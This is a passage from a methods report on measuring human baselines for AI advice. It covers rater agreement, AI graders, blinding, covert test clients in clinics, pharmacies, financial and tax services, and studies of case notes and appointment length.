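Rare failures also take many cases to find. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) suggests a practical minimum of 45 vignettes. An adviser who gives no unsafe advice in 45 cases could still have a true rate of unsafe advice as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure.

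### One rubric and several raters

The evaluator should settle the rubric before anyone sees the answers, because raters may otherwise decide what counts as serious after seeing who made the mistake. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate in advance how appropriate each of 4,249 possible actions was, on a nine-point scale, and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed that it was. But they built the list of actions from the suggestions of eight AI models. A rubric for comparing AI with people should also draw on human advice, since a person may suggest something sensible that none of the models did.

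Several people should rate each answer independently, and the evaluator should report how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most advice is safe. Suppose two raters judge 100 pieces of advice:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each calls 10% of the advice unsafe, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

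κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe, so their 90% overall agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

Raters given the same instructions can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 AI replies to mental health messages. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different philosophies of care. For example, one put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds. It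 is better to ask raters about specifics, such as whether the reply asked about a suicide plan, and to check whether each rater's scores give the same result when comparing AI with people.

Some cases have no single right answer. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians judge each case that lacked a usable label, and excluded those on which the physicians were split. The excluded cases made up over a third of the posts taken from Reddit but only 5 of the 45 textbook vignettes. Excluding them makes accuracy easier to score, but it also removes many of the questions people really ask.

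### Checking automated graders against people

Because physicians' time is expensive, many evaluators now have an AI model apply the rubric. Wu and colleagues checked their AI grader against three physicians on 1,410 judgements. Its average kappa with the physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Agreement between people is the right standard because a grader can't be expected to match people better than they match each other.

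High overall agreement between graders can hide frequent disagreement on difficult answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI graders, which disagreed on only 11.5% of free-text answers. But in a sample of 24 answers that deliberately included many hard ones, they agreed on just 13.

To measure a human baseline, researchers also have to check the grader on advice written or spoken by people. Wu and colleagues found that their grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Such a grader could make a nurse who says "get that looked at tonight" look less safe than she is, because she leaves a lot implied that a chatbot tends to spell out.

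### When hiding the source is not enough

Evaluators usually blind their raters by removing the adviser's name, but raters can often recognize AI advice by its length and polish. Blinding can work when answers are short. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), doctors' and AI answers both averaged between 40 and 47 words, and lay readers guessed the source no better than chance. Modern chatbots write more than that unless told otherwise. Evaluators should ask raters to guess the source and report how often the guesses are right. Even raters who can't identify the AI may reward its style, and each way of preventing this has a drawback.

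**Matching length.** Hua and colleagues cap AI answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. If the ordinary product has no such limit, a cap like this means testing advice that users wouldn't receive, and it may cut off a warning. Lengthening the human answers is worse. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters found Reddit replies clearer and more effective after an AI had edited them, so the edited replies no longer represented the forum's advice.

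**Extracting only the recommendation.** Reducing each answer to "stay home", "see a doctor" or "go to the emergency department" removes nearly all the style, but it also removes the conditions attached to the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six AI models four emergencies written as a patient might describe them. The models under-triaged 21% of the time when they had to reply with one letter for the level of care, and 50% of the time when they answered in prose. All the under-triaged prose answers advised being seen the same day, which the graders recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours", and most of the prose answers also said when to go to the emergency department instead. The models produced the letters and the prose separately, so some of the gap may come from real differences in the advice. Recording the condition along with the recommendation, as in "today, or emergency department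 if breathing gets worse", would keep more of the advice.

**Scoring actions.** A rater can check each answer against a list of things the person should and shouldn't do, as Wu and colleagues do. This gives no credit for polish, but it also ignores order and emphasis. In an example from Hua and colleagues, someone told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. The reply combined home remedies with a long list of emergency signs, and didn't ask the questions it needed answered until the end. This reply could get full marks on a checklist. Scoring actions is probably the best basis for the unsafe-advice rate, but lay readers should also see the original answer and say what they would do next.

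### What readers' ratings of financial advice measure

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, August 2026) appears to show that people give better financial advice than AI. The researchers recruited 285 American adults online. Each participant read advice on four of eight money decisions, such as whether to pay off debt, and rated it on ten seven-point scales. The advice came in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw a false one and some saw none.

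Readers preferred the expert style to the AI style on nine of the ten questions. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. A positive figure means readers preferred the expert or peer style to the AI style.

| Question | Expert vs AI | Peer vs AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fits the person's situation | 0.39 | 0.15 (not significant) |
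| Clear reasoning | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Unlikely to be misunderstood | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Low financial risk | 0.27 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Overall quality | 0.27 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Would trust it | 0.24 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Would follow it | 0.23 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Source seems knowledgeable | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.17 |

Without labels, the expert style still scored up to 0.60 higher on eight questions, so the preference wasn't simply prejudice against AI. Labels did have some effect, since AI-style advice with a false label scored 0.42 higher on overall quality than the same advice with no label.

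But no financial planner or forum member wrote any of this advice. In a companion paper on the same participants, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), Kapadia and colleagues explain that they generated the AI version first, then wrote the expert and forum versions by hand, keeping the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. They also gave the AI style an impersonal voice and ruled out personal anecdotes. The study therefore compares three ways of presenting the same advice, so it can't show whether planners advise better than chatbots. Kapadia and colleagues warn against treating the texts as typical of real advisers.

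The design shows why readers' ratings don't measure correctness. All three versions recommended the same thing, yet readers thought the expert version carried less financial risk. Using an older model, Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers rated AI answers that physicians had judged to be of low accuracy about as highly as answers from doctors. Such ratings may help predict whether people will follow advice, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether following it would be safe.

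## Sending covert test clients to professionals

A vignette shows what professionals say when they know they are being tested. A pharmacist may give quite different advice to an ordinary customer, and that is the advice a chatbot would replace. The usual way to measure it is to send a covert test client, a trained person who poses as a real client and records the advice. Medical researchers call these people standardised or simulated patients, and market researchers call them mystery shoppers.

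More open methods tend to make advisers look too good. *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology in the Form of Mystery Calls* (Kunow and Langer, 2023) explains that pharmacy staff overrate their own practice in surveys, interviews and vignettes, and change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Researchers can interview real patients afterwards, but they don't know what was wrong with those patients. If a doctor sends a coughing man home with antibiotics, researchers can't judge whether that was right unless they know what he had. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) points out that test clients solve this problem because the researchers chose the illness. Every adviser also gets the same case, so a hospital doesn't look worse because it attracts the sickest patients.

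### How a covert test works

The best-documented example is *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017), a study of tuberculosis care in three Chinese provinces.

The researchers started with a sampling frame, which is a list of the advisers that clients could have gone to. They chose one largely rural prefecture in each province and randomly drew 21 of the 24 rural counties in those prefectures. In each county they took the main hospital, up to ten township health centres and one village clinic for each centre. Random drawing allows the results to represent all the clinics on the list, not just those that were convenient to visit.

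They then wrote a script in which the test client opened by mentioning a fever and a cough that wasn't getting better. The client revealed the rest only if the doctor asked: the cough had lasted two to three weeks, and there were night sweats and a loss of appetite and weight. Scripts of this kind also give the client a family, a job and a smoking history.

For a later study in Sichuan, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained 21 local people for two weeks to play patients. They looked for volunteers who spoke the local dialect, had an education and job that fitted the character, and had no friends or relatives at the clinics. They also used medical examinations to rule out anyone with real symptoms that might confuse a doctor.

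Test clients avoid detection mostly by doing what other clients do. The Chinese test clients walked in, paid the normal fee and bought whatever the doctor prescribed, all while carrying a hidden recorder. The researchers also limited the number of visits. Test clients with other illnesses were visiting village clinics for the same project, and a second stranger might have aroused suspicion, so the researchers planned to send a tuberculosis case to only 49 of the 209 village clinics.

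After each visit, the test client answered a structured questionnaire, which the researchers checked against the recording. In Sichuan, an investigator met the client straight after the visit and went through the questionnaire and recording with them. Speed matters because a test client who sees several doctors can easily mix them up.

Weeks later, the researchers asked the village and township doctors whether they had suspected any patient of being fake. Nine of 243 said yes, and in six cases their description matched the test client. If many more had suspected a visit, the researchers would have had to check whether excluding those visits changed the results.

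The last step is to score each visit against a standard set in advance. Sylvia and colleagues counted a visit as correct if the doctor referred the patient or recommended a chest X-ray or sputum test. By this standard, doctors correctly managed 111 of 274 cases (41%). The rate was 28% in village clinics, 38% in township centres and 90% in county hospitals.

The standard was lenient. Doctors could pass even if they gave unnecessary drugs, and they gave antibiotics unrelated to tuberculosis in 61% of visits. If the researchers had required county hospitals to order a sputum test, only 5% of the visits there would have passed. Kwan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each component separately.

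The 41% is also an average over visits to clinics, and patients don't use all clinics equally. Sylvia and colleagues asked rural households where they would first go with a cough and fever that had lasted two weeks. About 46% said the village clinic, 31% the township centre and 23% a county or higher-level hospital. If visits are weighted by these answers, about 46% of first visits would count as correct. But a referral helps only if the next doctor manages the patient correctly. When the researchers followed patients through their referrals, using the areas where they had tested all three levels, the estimate was 40%.

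### What doctors know and what they do

After the covert visits, the researchers went back to the village and township doctors and openly presented the same case as a vignette, with one interviewer playing the patient and another taking notes. The doctors managed 81% of these cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than the roughly 36% that doctors at these two levels managed in the covert visits. The 41% given above is higher than 36% because it includes county hospitals, which did not do the vignette.

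The know-do gap is the difference between what advisers say they would do in a vignette and what they do with a client they believe is real. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) compares the Chinese study with one in Delhi. Doctors in Delhi used appropriate tests 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than in covert visits. The gap in China on a similar measure, the use of chest X-rays or sputum tests, was 47 points. Doctors also prescribed fewer unnecessary drugs in vignettes, with a difference of 24 points for antibiotics in China. The vignettes therefore understated both how often doctors left out useful care and how often they gave harmful care.

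Lack of knowledge can't explain a gap between two tests of the same doctors on the same case. Overwork doesn't explain much of the gap in rural China either, because test clients found an average of only 1 other patient waiting at township centres and 0.5 at village clinics. Equipment may explain some of the gap. Township centres with an X-ray machine and someone to operate it did 18 points better than the others, but a doctor without a machine could still have referred the patient.

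Money is a more convincing explanation. Recommending a referral in a vignette costs a doctor nothing, but in a real clinic it sends a paying customer elsewhere. Kwan and colleagues describe an experiment in Beijing, where hospitals gave doctors a share of the pharmacy's sales. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits by test clients with a viral sore throat, which antibiotics don't cure, but in 14% of visits when the clients indicated that they would buy their medicines elsewhere.

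Reasonable caution may also explain some of the gap. Most people with a cough don't have tuberculosis, and a doctor may prefer to wait and see whether the cough clears up. Doctors are probably less likely to choose waiting in a vignette, since they can guess that researchers who travel to a village are asking about something more serious than a cold.

The size of the gap depends on the illness. Meng and colleagues tested doctors in Sichuan on diabetes and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). The table shows how often the doctors made the right diagnosis.

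| Case and type of clinic | Vignette | Covert visit |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, township centre | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Diabetes, village clinic | 28.2% | 6.8% |
| Angina, township centre | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Angina, village clinic | 14.7% | 12.8% |

For angina there was almost no gap in diagnosis, but the doctors asked fewer of the right questions and gave worse treatment in the covert visits. An evaluator therefore can't estimate real practice by subtracting a standard amount from a vignette score.

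A human baseline drawn from vignettes will usually overstate the quality of the advice that people get in practice. An AI adviser that handled the tuberculosis case correctly 70% of the time would look worse than the village and township doctors on the vignette, where they scored 81%, but almost twice as good as the same doctors in practice. The comparison with practice is the relevant one for a patient deciding where to take a cough.

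Comparing an AI with these professionals is fair only if the AI takes the same test. It must start from the test client's opening sentence and be told about the client's night sweats and weight loss only if it asks.

### Pharmacies that know a test is coming

Pharmacies are a likely alternative to a chatbot for minor illnesses, since they are easy to reach and don't require an appointment. Three studies sent test clients to pharmacies with different amounts of warning. *Assessment of counselling for acute diarrhoea in German pharmacies* (Langer, Bull and colleagues, 2017) tested every pharmacy in the city of Neubrandenburg without telling any of them. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* (Coppes, Prins and colleagues, 2025) tested Dutch pharmacies that pay for regular mystery shopping. *The Quality of Advice Provided by Pharmacists to Patients*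 (Ertl, Chalmers and Bereznicki, 2020) tested Tasmanian pharmacies that had agreed to take part.

| | Langer and colleagues | Coppes and colleagues | Ertl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | All 21 in the city | 64 subscribers | 14 of 48 invited |
| Warning | None | Topic but not date | Consent from managers and staff |
| Request | Diarrhoea remedy for a grandmother of 74 or a partner of 30 | Diarrhoea remedy for a relative of 71 with diabetes | Heartburn remedy, bruise cream or St John's wort for a relative on a blood thinner |
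| Visits | 84 | 64 | 41 |
| Result | 3.3 of 9 points covered on average | 25% gave adequate advice | 24% reached the preferred outcome |

The German test clients scored whether staff asked six questions, such as how long the symptoms had lasted, and explained three things about the medicine. Staff explained the dose in 87% of visits but asked about other illnesses and medicines in only 7%. Pharmacies covered 48% of the points when the client described the problem, but 26% when the client asked for loperamide, a common diarrhoea drug, by name. Chatbot users also make both kinds of request, so a baseline needs to include them in realistic proportions. The score weights every point equally, so it can't be converted into a rate of unsafe advice.

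The Dutch study used a narrower standard, closer to a safety measure. The relative was taking drugs that can damage the kidneys when someone is dehydrated. Adequate advice meant either suggesting a temporary change to those drugs, which pharmacists call sick-day guidance, or sending the person to a doctor. Sixteen of the 64 pharmacies gave adequate advice, but none of the 26 that failed to ask about illnesses and medicines did.

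In Tasmania the result depended heavily on who served the client. Clients got the preferred outcome in 9 of the 16 visits that involved a pharmacist, but in only 1 of the 25 that assistants handled alone. The baseline would therefore be 56% for seeing a pharmacist and 24% for walking into a pharmacy and speaking to whoever is at the counter. Most AI users who say they would have "asked a pharmacist" presumably mean the second.

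Asking for consent can bias the result because staff who expect a test may be more careful for a while, and because the pharmacies that agree may be better than the ones that refuse. Ertl and colleagues suspect that more confident pharmacies volunteered. Nobody knows how the 34 that didn't take part would have done, but if they had reached the preferred outcome in only 10% of visits, the figure for all 48 would be about 14%, not 24%. Coppes and colleagues likewise think that their subscribers may be more ambitious than the average Dutch pharmacy. The researchers also told pharmacists in advance that the topic was diarrhoea and pointed them to the guidelines, though they didn't mention sick-day guidance.

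The three results came from different tasks and scoring methods, so comparing them can't show how much these biases matter. But if pharmacies that volunteered and knew about the test gave good advice in a quarter of visits, ordinary pharmacies probably do no better.

Researchers can ask for consent without losing many advisers. Sylvia and colleagues asked Chinese doctors to agree to a visit within the next six months, and none refused. The visits to village and township doctors began about five weeks later. This approach largely avoids selection, but a doctor who remembers the agreement may take more care with strangers.

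### Testers who differ in one trait

The studies above measure the quality of advice, which requires only one visit to each adviser. A paired audit study measures whether advisers treat people unequally. Researchers send each adviser two testers who follow the same script and differ, as far as possible, in only one trait, such as sex or ethnicity, and compare the advice they get. Some studies instead assign testers to advisers at random and compare the average results for each type of tester. Researchers have long used audits of this kind to study discrimination in housing and employment.

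An audit can find no difference between groups of clients even when all of them get bad advice. *Use of standardised patients to assess gender differences* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019), as described by Kwan and colleagues, reports one such result. Twenty-two male and female testers took the same tuberculosis cases to doctors in two Indian cities. The doctors were more likely to ask men about smoking and alcohol, but they managed men and women equally well and gave them unnecessary medicines equally often.

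Building a baseline starts with a quality test, because marginal risk depends on how often human advice is unsafe. An audit then shows whether the same rate applies to all users. If human advisers give one group worse advice and the AI doesn't, the AI's marginal risk is lower for that group than the average.

In practice two testers never differ in only one trait. One may be more confident or better dressed, so researchers need several testers of each kind to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the person. The choice of testers can also hide discrimination. Kwan and colleagues note that doctors might treat educated men and women alike but treat poor women worse than poor men, and a study that used only educated testers would miss this discrimination.

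### Financial advisers

Financial advice is harder to score than a tuberculosis case. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, an audit study that sent trained men and women to financial advisers in Hong Kong in 2018–19, explains why. The right product depends on the client's goals, income and willingness to take risks, and later returns don't show whether the advice was good, because a sensible investment can lose money. A script solves part of the problem by specifying the client's circumstances. It also helps to look for advice that would be wrong for almost any client, such as putting all their savings into one company's shares.

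Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent test clients to advisers in the Boston area to ask how to invest their retirement savings of roughly $50,000 or $100,000. The researchers randomly gave each client one of four existing investments:

- a portfolio with 30% in an industry that had recently done well, from a client who wanted more of the same
- a portfolio with 30% in the shares of the client's own employer
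- a diversified, low-fee mix of index funds, which simply follow the market, and bonds
- savings certificates only

The first two are common mistakes, and the third is roughly what textbooks recommend. A good adviser would correct the first two and leave the third as it is.

The advisers generally supported clients who chased recent returns, but they told clients with the low-fee portfolio to change it. They suggested an actively managed fund, which typically charges higher fees, in nearly half the visits and encouraged an index fund in 7.5%. Most of the advisers earned commission. They did ask about details such as income and occupation in more than three quarters of the visits.

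Test clients in the study had to pass a short test on financial products and complete a questionnaire within 24 hours of each visit, and they weren't paid until they had done so. They also handed in the adviser's business card so that the audit company could check by phone that the visit had happened.

The visits date from around 2008, however, and advisers today may well be keener on index funds. Many advisers also wouldn't recommend specific funds until the client had moved money to their firm, so the study mostly measured first conversations rather than everything a real client would get. And a fund with high fees is poor value, but recommending one doesn't count as unsafe advice unless the evaluator has defined the loss from fees as a serious harm.

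### Tax preparers

Tax returns are easier to score because the correct refund is a number. In 2014 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly selected offices of tax-preparation chains in one metropolitan area. Some played a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. The others played a mechanic who, like his wife, had side income. GAO worked out the correct returns beforehand with help from tax experts.

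According to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Four others were within $52 of it. The remaining 13 overstated the refund by $100 to $3,718, mostly because they left out side income or claimed a tax credit for the child who lived elsewhere. A client would probably have been pleased with the larger refund until the tax authority asked for the excess back.

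Some of these errors came from preparers who knew the rule and didn't follow it, much like the doctors who recommended an X-ray only in the vignette. Two preparers showed the investigator what the refund would be with and without the side income, then left the income out.

The same testimony shows why researchers need test clients even when they have many official records. Tax audits for 2006 to 2009 suggest that 60% of returns by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves. But people with complicated taxes are more likely to pay for help, and a preparer may make an error because the client gave the wrong information, so the difference doesn't show that paying for help causes errors. In the covert visits, GAO controlled both the difficulty of the return and what the client told the preparer.

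Nineteen visits are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, 2 correct refunds out of 19 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 33%. GAO says its results don't generalise to the industry. It visited only chains with at least ten offices, and no accountants or law firms. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) still relies on these visits and an earlier set from 2006 for its undercover evidence, although 57% of individual taxpayers used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024. Anyone who compares a current AI with human tax preparers may have to use a human baseline more than ten years old or collect a new one.

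### How many visits are enough

Researchers often send several test clients to the same clinic to save travel. But visits to one clinic tend to have similar results because they share the same staff, habits and equipment, so a second visit adds less information than a visit to a new clinic would.

The within-clinic correlation, usually written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if two visits to the same clinic are no more alike than visits to different clinics, and 1 if every visit to a clinic has the same result. With *n* visits in total and *m* visits to each clinic, the number of independent visits that would give the same precision is:

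effective visits = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 3 visits to each of 100 clinics and a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

300 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 300 / 1.6 ≈ 188

Now suppose that advisers gave correct advice in 40% of the visits. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 188) ≈ 0.07

The estimate is therefore 40%, give or take 7 percentage points. Treating the 300 visits as independent would give a margin of 5.5 points, which is too narrow. The difference could matter in a deployment decision if the AI's score is 6 points away from the human one.

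Christian, Gerdtham and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Quality Gaps in TB Screening in South Africa*, analysed 143 covert visits to 39 clinics, an average of between three and four per clinic. If the correlation between visits to the same clinic were also 0.3, the 143 visits would provide as much information as about 79 independent ones.

To estimate the average quality of advice across many advisers, it is usually better to visit more clinics once each than to visit the same clinics repeatedly. Fewer visits per clinic also make staff less likely to notice the test clients. Repeated visits are useful for comparing individual clinics or for finding out whether one clinic's advice varies from day to day.

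Results can also cluster by tester, because one person may be better than another at seeming ill. In the Chinese study, differences between testers explained only 7% of the variation in correct management. With two or three testers, researchers have little chance of detecting this clustering.

### What test clients can't measure

Test clients can describe a cough but can't fake a broken arm, a pregnancy or a high temperature. They also have to avoid invasive examinations, so researchers can record that a doctor ordered a test but not what the doctor would have done with the result. Sylvia and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether county doctors who ordered a chest X-ray suspected tuberculosis or ordered one for everybody. They later showed those doctors X-rays from real tuberculosis patients, and only 32% mentioned the disease as a possible diagnosis.

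It is hard to justify sending a child into a clinic under false pretences. The German pharmacy study got around a similar difficulty by having testers ask on behalf of a relative. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* (Aung, Montagu and colleagues, 2012) describes another approach, used in Myanmar. An actor playing a mother brought doctors a life-size doll of a five-year-old boy with a fever, and the doctors knew it was a test. Their scores were close to those they got when an observer watched them treat real children. But the doctors knew they were being watched in both situations, so the agreement is not evidence of how they behave when alone with a patient. The agreement was also no better than chance on questions about the child's symptoms, where the two sets of scores matched 92% of the time and chance alone would have produced about 93%.

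Covert tests also measure only a first visit by a stranger. In the Chinese study, 11% of doctors asked the patient to come back, and the test clients never did. A doctor who plans to order an X-ray if the cough hasn't improved in a week would count as a failure. Doctors may also treat patients they know differently from strangers, especially in a village. If an AI user has seen the same family doctor for twenty years, a stranger's first visit is a poor measure of the advice that user would otherwise get.

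Test clients describe their symptoms better than most patients because they have rehearsed details such as when a cough started. Kwan and colleagues note that real patients may give a confused account that misleads the doctor. Human advice may therefore be worse in practice than covert tests suggest, although confused users will mislead a chatbot as well.

A baseline has three parts (reach, advice and action), and a covert test mainly measures advice. It can't measure action, because the test client isn't ill and won't follow the advice. It can provide some evidence on reach if researchers record failed visits. In China, test clients found no doctor at 5 of the 279 facilities. Sylvia and colleagues left these out, which makes sense in a study of doctors' decisions. Counting the five as failures lowers the overall rate from 41% to 40%. The difference would be far larger for services that are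 often busy or closed, such as helplines, which researchers test with covert calls.

### Deceiving professionals and using up their time

Covert tests deceive people who are trying to do their job, and they use time that could have gone to real clients. In the Chinese study, 274 visits of about 11 minutes each took about 50 hours of doctors' time, though the test clients paid the usual fees and few patients were waiting. The Boston study demanded more, with roughly 280 visits of about an hour each to advisers who mostly lived on commission and had no chance of earning any from these visits.

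The usual justification for sending covert test clients is that the public needs to know how good the advice is and that no other method measures it accurately. This is more convincing when the study is large enough to give a useful answer. A handful of visits to busy clinics may waste professionals' time and yield little useful information.

Ethics committees differ on whether advisers have to consent. The two committees that reviewed the Chinese study accepted general consent to an unannounced visit. Langer and colleagues didn't ask for consent. Their university had no ethics committee when the study began, so the committee formed later approved it retrospectively. Skipping consent avoids the selection problem, but it leaves advisers no way to refuse. Researchers who skip consent have a stronger duty to ensure that nobody can identify individual advisers from the results. Langer and colleagues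 published only anonymous scores and gave each pharmacy private feedback on how it compared with the others.

GAO, by contrast, planned to refer the problems it found to the tax authority. That may be right for a public watchdog that finds people breaking the law. But if professionals expect that a test could lead to punishment, fewer will agree to take part in research, and those who do will be even less typical of their profession.

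The test clients also need protection. They may have to refuse an injection or a blood test without revealing that they are testers, and Kwan and colleagues advise researchers to find out what could go wrong in each setting before sending anyone. Some cases may be too risky to act out. A conscientious doctor could send a tester who pretends to be suicidal to an emergency department, where the tester would take a bed from someone who needs it.

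## Measuring professionals under ordinary time pressure

Covert test clients show how professionals treat a stranger with a scripted problem, but real clients often have several problems or a long history with the adviser. Researchers can measure everyday work with real clients by recording consultations, asking experts to review the notes, or linking the length of appointments to the decisions professionals made in them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, but the same methods would work for a debt adviser's meetings and case files.

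### Recordings

To measure the advice clients actually hear, researchers get permission from the professional and the clients, record consecutive appointments, and score the transcripts with the rubric they use for the AI. The review *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* cites observational studies in which discussions about lung cancer screening lasted as little as 57 seconds and covered little about possible harms. A chatbot that explains the pros and cons of a scan should be compared with what doctors say in these short discussions rather than what they could explain in half an hour.

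Professionals who know they are being recorded may take more care than usual. Researchers can check for this by comparing a doctor's prescriptions and referrals on recorded days with those on other days. Clients can also refuse to be recorded. Those with embarrassing problems probably refuse more often, and these may be the problems that people prefer to take to a chatbot. Raters also can't be sure from a recording what was wrong with the patient, whereas a test client's condition is set by the script.

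### Case notes

Clinicians write notes anyway, so reviewing them doesn't change the consultation, and a study can cover thousands of visits. But a note is only a summary. A doctor who tells a mother to come back if her baby stops drinking may not write it down, and a rater will then count the warning as missing. A doctor can also record a thorough examination after taking only a quick look.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied visit notes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave half of them AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Then 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the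 tool.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The error rates without the tool are more useful as a human baseline. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 57% of visits. The same calculation gives about 35% for diagnostic errors.

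These rates are unreliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement beyond chance on whether it contained an error was low (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error). This is less of a problem when the same raters compare two groups without knowing which is which. But a baseline depends on the rate itself, which could have been very different with a stricter or more lenient panel.

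Clinicians also wrote longer notes with the tool. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with it and 490 without it, so some of the "errors" it prevented may have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rather than physicians rate the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. They suggest this may be because an AI was rating notes that clinicians had written with an AI checking them.

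An error in the notes also doesn't always mean that the patient was harmed. Among patients of clinicians without the tool who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% said they weren't feeling better. Most minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. The rate of unsafe advice is therefore far lower than the 57% rate of treatment errors.

A later trial in the same network measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for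 differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial might have missed a real benefit. A co-author told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Until someone runs a trial that large, evaluators shouldn't assume that an adviser with better-rated notes causes less harm.

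### Longer appointments and better decisions

Many doctors and patients believe that short appointments lead to worse care. Researchers can test this on a large scale with electronic records, which show when a doctor started and ended each examination. In *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023) used these times for 8.1 million visits to American primary care doctors in 2017. The median doctor averaged 18.9 minutes per patient.

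Harder cases take longer, so simply comparing long visits with short ones would be misleading. Visits with five or more recorded diagnoses lasted 9.1 minutes longer than visits with one. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each doctor's longer visits with that doctor's shorter ones, and adjusted for the number of diagnoses, the patient's chronic conditions and other characteristics.

| Questionable prescription | Share of relevant visits | Change per extra minute (percentage points) |
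|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary antibiotic for a respiratory infection | 55.7% | −0.11 |
| Opioid together with a benzodiazepine (a sedative) for pain | 3.4% | −0.01 |
| Drug that people of 65 or over should usually avoid | 1.1% | +0.004 |

By these figures, ten more minutes would reduce unnecessary antibiotics by only about one percentage point, from roughly 56% to 55%. Even that may overstate the benefit of time, because writing a prescription can be the quickest way to end a visit, and some visits may be short because of the decision to prescribe.

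*The effect of workload on primary care doctors on referral rates* (Pilvar and Watt, 2024) avoids the problem that harder cases take longer by studying days when one of a practice's doctors was briefly absent. It covers 9.4 million consultations in London between 2012 and 2019. The absences gave the remaining doctors about 2% more appointments, and presumably had little to do with how ill that day's patients were. Busier doctors prescribed more antibiotics and referred more patients for assessment, but their patients were no more likely to come back with the same condition.

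Being rushed may not be the only reason. When a colleague was away, more patients had a remote consultation or saw a doctor other than their usual one, and either could make a doctor more cautious. A human baseline should include these effects, since patients on a busy day experience them together. But the study can't show how much a few extra minutes with the usual doctor would help.

Other studies have had mixed results. Pilvar and Watt cite one study in which doctors under pressure made fewer referrals and another in which they prescribed fewer opioids. *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* covers five American clinics that used 15-minute appointments for pain. Patients there who weren't already taking opioids were less likely to start them for new pain than patients with longer appointments. According to *A new marker of primary care utilization*,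 doctors whose visits are longer on average tend to provide better care, but experiments that varied visit length for the same doctors haven't shown this effect. More careful doctors may both take longer and provide better care.

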